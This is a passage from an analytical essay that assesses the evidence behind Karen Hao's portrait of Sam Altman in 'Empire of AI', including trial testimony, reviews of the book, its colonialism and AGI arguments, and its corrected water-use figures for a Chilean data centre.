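This claim is the best supported of the main ones. Hao attributes it to several unnamed senior executives. Hagey reports Murati's complaint that Altman would first say whatever got people to do what he wanted, then undermine them if that failed. At the trial, Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "not always".

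Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had counted this as lying. This is more useful evidence than most of the memo because Altman was speaking directly to him and Pachocki.

Other examples are weaker. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he heard this from Murati, who was repeating what Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told her. He didn't check it with Lightcap or anyone else. He also faulted Altman for never giving a firm answer when Dario Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright. That complaint is about indecision, which conflict avoidance explains at least as well as dishonesty does.

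There is some reason to trust Sutskever as a witness against Altman. When he was deposed, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. However, he and Murati had each founded a competing AI company, so neither was disinterested.

### The case for Altman

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. He rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say that. These general denials do not address the particular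 episodes.

Altman was more forthcoming with Farrow and Marantz than with Hao. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) notes that he gave them numerous interviews for their article. Their investigation therefore includes his answers, though he told them he did not remember some disputed conversations.

Reid Hoffman, the investor and former OpenAI director, looked into the firing and found no clear offence. This counts against the rumours of a crime or hidden scandal that spread while the board stayed silent. But the directors had accused Altman of a long pattern of misleading them, and a search for one serious offence would probably miss that.

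The staff letter is strong evidence that employees supported Altman. Sutskever testified that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way, which suggests that the board badly misjudged them. The letter is much weaker evidence about Altman's honesty, because hardly anyone who signed it apart from Sutskever had seen the memo, and some signers had money at stake. McCauley also testified to reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup".

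Some of the strongest evidence for Altman concerns the directors' conduct. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. As far as he knew, nobody interviewed the witnesses he had suggested in his memo. Within a day or two of the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders take over. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. The talks were extremely brief and failed over practical obstacles, but they would have alarmed anyone who suspected the directors of favouring a rival. Sutskever also recalled Toner telling executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

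After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI, the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or finances. That fits Hao's explanation better than it fits the story of warring factions. It leaves open whether Altman was dishonest, since dishonest conduct doesn't always oblige a board to fire someone.

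WilmerHale produced no written report, so outsiders can't settle the matter by reading its findings. Farrow and Marantz found that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told the two journalists that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved in the investigation disputed his account. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, but was too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. A written report might well have helped Altman if the lawyers had found his explanations convincing.

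### What the court decided

Musk had sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission and enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman, among other things. His lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's character, which is how so much sworn testimony about the firing became public.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, WMOT (2026) reported. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his lawsuit outside the three-year limit. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026), but she was talking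 about the deadline.

Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) points out that the jurors never reached the merits of Musk's claims. The court did not decide whether Altman had lied to directors about safety reviews, misquoted McCauley or deceived Murati, or whether the board was right to fire him. The finding about what Musk knew by 2021 weakens his claim that OpenAI kept him uninformed, but it has no bearing on what Altman told the board two years later. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported, but even a successful appeal over the deadline would not by itself establish who was telling the truth in 2023.

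## How have reviewers, admirers and critics judged the portrait?

Reviewers mostly believed Hao's account of Altman but disagreed about the theory she builds around it. Several who disliked the theory still praised her reporting. The most damaging criticism of the book concerns water rather than Altman's conduct.

### Praise and prizes

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and former White House official, reviewed the book for *The New York Times* and called it "excellent and deeply reported". In a line Hendrix quotes, Wu also welcomed it as "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley". That praise applies at least as much to the chapters set in Kenya and Chile as to the boardroom scenes.

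Deck found the inside history "forensic and comprehensive", and picked out the detail that Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence at two company retreats. He also thought the empire argument compelling, but noticed that it often becomes less prominent when the story returns to San Francisco. Australian Book Review's reviewer admired Hao's ability to obtain "the most intimate revelations" about the men directing the technology.

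The Science News review *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?* calls the book a "jaw-dropping indictment" of the industry and describes Hao's Altman as "powerful and morally gray", which is milder than much of what her sources told her. Hao's remedies include public education, stricter transparency rules and research into other kinds of AI. The reviewer thought them "a little rudimentary" but a good start.

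The National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave Hao its nonfiction award on 26 March. The committee's chair, Christoph Irmscher, called the book "a gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones". Hao's website also lists the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award, which honours journalists whose books draw attention to public issues. According to Texas State Library's *2026 NYPL’s Helen Bernstein Book Award for Excellence in Journalism Finalists* (2026), an 11-person committee read over 100 books to choose the finalists. Prize juries don't re-interview an author's sources, so the awards add little evidence for any particular claim about Altman.

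Admirers who work on the ethics of AI tend to value the chapters set outside Silicon Valley most. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, praises Hao for revealing the human and environmental costs behind AI products. Others like Hao's history of AI hype. ISRF's *How Do We Escape Today's AI?* discusses her account of the Perceptron, a simple pattern-matching machine of the 1950s. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, advertised it as similar to the human brain, and the essay faults the press for reporting his marketing as fact.

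In praise printed on Hao's website, Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, calls Altman "a cunning young man with outsized ambition" who condemned the world to a destructive kind of AI. She holds him personally responsible for much of what Hao attributes to a system.

### Comparisons with *The Optimist*

The Economist reviewed Hao's book together with Hagey's and called both excellent, but thought Hao's distance from OpenAI gave her account more bite. It found that the books differ on whether the end justifies the means. Hagey seems to think it does, and attributes some of Altman's behaviour to a dislike of conflict and Silicon Valley's usual haste. Hao sees a betrayal of OpenAI's mission, though she is also hard on the heads of rival companies. The reviewer concluded from both books that Hao's concerns about Altman "seem valid".

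Shakeel Hashim, who reviewed *Empire of AI* and Hagey's *The Optimist* for Transformer, preferred *The Optimist*. He called Hao's reporting "exemplary" and her book the more damning, but thought its polemics and lack of focus often undermined the reporting. He thought Hagey did better at connecting Altman's early fibs to what happened later at OpenAI. Benjamin Wallace-Wells of *The New Yorker* was more sympathetic to Hao's wider argument. He called her reporting inside OpenAI "exceptional", and she persuaded him that the public should think less about whether AI is sentient and more about labour and the environment.

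Some readers accept the portrait but not the rest of the book. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman’s track record of manipulation*, recommends the book while calling it "half hitpiece", and collects its passages on Altman to explain why his power is frightening. The writer admits the irony of using the book this way when it accuses the AI industry of ignoring powerless people.

### The comparison with colonialism

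The Economist says Hao "goes too far" in likening AI companies to colonial empires. She also compares the AI boom to the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton that, she writes, "only served to intensify slavery". Hashim, who objects more strongly, thinks she is at her best on the Kenyan workers who suffered psychological trauma, but he finds the repeated comparisons distasteful and fears they trivialise slavery and conquest.

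He also disputes her economics. Hao cites *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that technological revolutions tend to reverse progress for people without power. Hashim answers that technology has, over time, improved life expectancy and child mortality across all of society. (Acemoglu supplied a blurb for Hao's book.)

Hao writes in the book that AI companies do not use the overt violence of the old empires, but resemble them in how they take resources and labour. She was still using colonial vocabulary in August 2026, when she told Mahale, in *How the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*, that "the only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local".

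The cotton gin supports the narrow point that an invention can enrich its owners and make life worse for the people doing the work. Gains that arrived generations later did not help those who died enslaved. But one example can't show that technological revolutions usually go this way, and Hashim's long-run evidence counts against that claim.

The comparison with empire is also weak because the people Hao describes can sometimes refuse what companies want. WIRED reports that Google dropped a planned data centre near Santiago, Chile, after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, a kind of victory colonial subjects seldom won. Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, shares Hao's alarm about where AI is heading but thinks the technology's future form is "anything but certain", which is also hard to reconcile with a fixed colonial order.

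### AGI and catastrophic risk

Hashim complains that Hao argues against the wrong definition of AGI. She spends whole chapters on what "intelligence" means, and because nobody can define it cleanly, she dismisses AGI as absurd. But OpenAI defines AGI by the work it can do. You can test that without a theory of intelligence, just as you can tell that a crane lifts more than a person without a theory of strength. Hashim adds that Hao, having dismissed the technology, never examines how it would affect the economy.

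Hao told Democracy Now! that the concept of AGI is not "scientifically grounded". She has a point that it is loosely defined. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how much supervision a system may need, what its work may cost or who decides when it qualifies, and a company raising money has reasons to interpret the definition generously. But a loose definition can still describe something real. Hao is not against AI in general. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* notes that she explores its potential for scientific discovery, and she presents an Indigenous project to revive the Māori language as a better model.

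Hao's scepticism looks weaker at the end of 2026 than it did on publication, because AI systems have become far more capable since she finished writing. That alone doesn't settle whether any of them meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. But the possibility Hashim wanted her to consider is no longer remote, and her refusal to consider it has dated the book.

Hao's political argument would be stronger if she took AGI seriously. If a few companies could automate most paid work, it would matter even more who controlled them.

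Hashim says Hao dismisses catastrophic scenarios as speculative and distracting, and barely mentions the present harms of open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. *Jacobin*'s reviewer admired her dismissal of the catastrophic scenarios because it kept attention on problems that already exist. Hao's own argument is partly about motive. She sees people who predict doom and people who predict paradise as essentially alike, since both are pushing to build more powerful machines.

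Warnings about AI's future risks could be true even if Hao is right about whom they serve. Hashim objects that she treats risks as if nobody should address them until they arrive. That would be a poor rule for dangers that take years to prepare for, and preparing for them doesn't stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

Hao's lack of interest in AI catastrophe helps her portrait of Altman in one respect. Many of his accusers at OpenAI were Doomers. Hao had her own reasons to be hard on him, but they were different from theirs, so she is unlikely to have believed these accusers out of loyalty to their cause.

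### The water error

The worst known factual error in the book is in its twelfth chapter, on AI's environmental impact. Hao wrote that the data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. She repeated the claim in at least one interview. About six months after publication, Andy Masley pointed out in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Masley, 2025) that the claim could not be true. Masley runs a group in Washington that is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

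Hao started with the 169 litres of drinking water a second given in Google's filing, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. She divided this by 5,097,946 litres, her figure for what Cerrillos used in 2019, and got 1,045. But 5.1 million litres a year among 88,000 people is about 0.16 litres each per day, less than a person needs to drink. The Cerrillos figure was in cubic metres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres.

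The wrong unit came from the local water agency's answer to a freedom-of-information request. In an exchange with Masley under his post, Hao explained that the number had looked strange to her before publication. Her Chilean collaborator asked the agency whether it had meant cubic metres but never got a reply. Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the story then corroborated the number, so Hao used it.

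On 17 December Hao (2025) published a correction and took full responsibility. She now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She also corrected a passage saying that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That range was the underlying study's estimate of water withdrawn, most of which returns to its source after cooling power stations. The study's estimate of water consumed was about a tenth as large. Masley commended her for both changes.

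They still disagree about Cerrillos, where her corrected ratio is nearly five times his.

| | Data centre's yearly use | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao, first edition | 5.33 billion litres | 5.1 million litres, household use in Cerrillos | 1,045 times |
| Hao, corrected | 5.33 billion litres | 5.1 billion litres, household use in Cerrillos | 1.045 times |
| Masley | 1.77 billion litres | 54.1 billion litres, all use in the municipal system | 3 percent of the system, or 0.22 of Cerrillos |

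Most of the difference comes from how much water Hao and Masley each expect the data centre to draw. Hao uses the permitted maximum. Masley argues that companies ask for enough to cover the worst case and then use far less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had the same permitted maximum and used about a fifth of it. Masley rounded that up to roughly a quarter and assumed a million gallons a day for Cerrillos.

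Hao and Masley also compare it with different measures of water use. Hao counts only households in Cerrillos, which use about 160 litres per person per day. Masley counts everything the municipal system supplies to around 650,000 people, probably including businesses, or about 230 litres each. Three percent of that supply is the share of 19,500 people, or 22% of the population of Cerrillos.

Masley also made a mistake, taking a million gallons a day to be 1.77 billion litres a year when it is about 1.39 billion. Correcting it lowers his results to about 2.6 percent and 0.19, which strengthens his case.

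Hao refuses to discount the maximum because researchers don't agree how large the discount should be, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, sought 48 percent more for three data centres in Aragon, Spain. Her new sentence is defensible if readers notice the word "could", but few data centres would draw their maximum every second of the year. Masley's approach is more realistic, though it relies on a single site in Oregon. The true figure would probably have been well below 1.045, but it can't be measured because Google abandoned the project.

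The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* accepts the rest of Hao's data but complains that she corrected the number without changing the chapter's thesis. The complaint is fair, because taking 1,000 times a town's water would be plunder, while taking a fifth of it, or even all of it, is a matter for a serious planning dispute. That dispute would still have mattered in a country with a long drought. Experts told WIRED that data centres' water use is a small risk in many places but a big problem where water is already scarce.

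The chapters about Altman rely on interviews, memos and messages, so the confusion over units doesn't affect them directly. Murati has also since confirmed many of her complaints under oath. But the way the error got into print is a reason for caution about the whole book. Hao noticed that something looked wrong, sought confirmation, and found people who agreed, some of whom had probably relied on the same bad number. The accounts of the firing that trace back to Murati carry the same risk of seeming to confirm each other when they share a source.

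The water figure was also unusually easy to check, since anyone could divide it by 88,000. Nobody can use arithmetic to check a former Y Combinator founder's statement to Hao that Altman had smiled uncontrollably only once, when he learned he would run the firm.

### Altman's defenders

Hardly any defenders of Altman or OpenAI have publicly answered the book's specific claims about him. Altman named no errors in his post before publication. Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026) takes its title from remarks by Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, who had said that the standard communications playbook doesn't apply to the company. The reviewer thought the remarks were a decent summary of Hao's thesis about a company that wants to seem exceptional and avoid scrutiny.

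The industry has been more willing to argue about resources. WIRED reports that the cochairs of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, wrote an opinion piece calling data centres' water use minimal, and that the group shared one of Masley's posts about energy prices. Masley denies taking industry money. The introduction to *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) calls him "the most influential debunker of data center myths". His critique of Hao's book is about water and does not dispute her account of Altman's honesty.

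The closest thing to a detailed defence of Altman is in *The Optimist*, where people who like him accept much of what happened but explain it more kindly. OpenAI's silence leaves readers without a rival account of the meetings and messages Hao describes. It doesn't prove her right, since a company may stay silent to avoid spreading an accusation.
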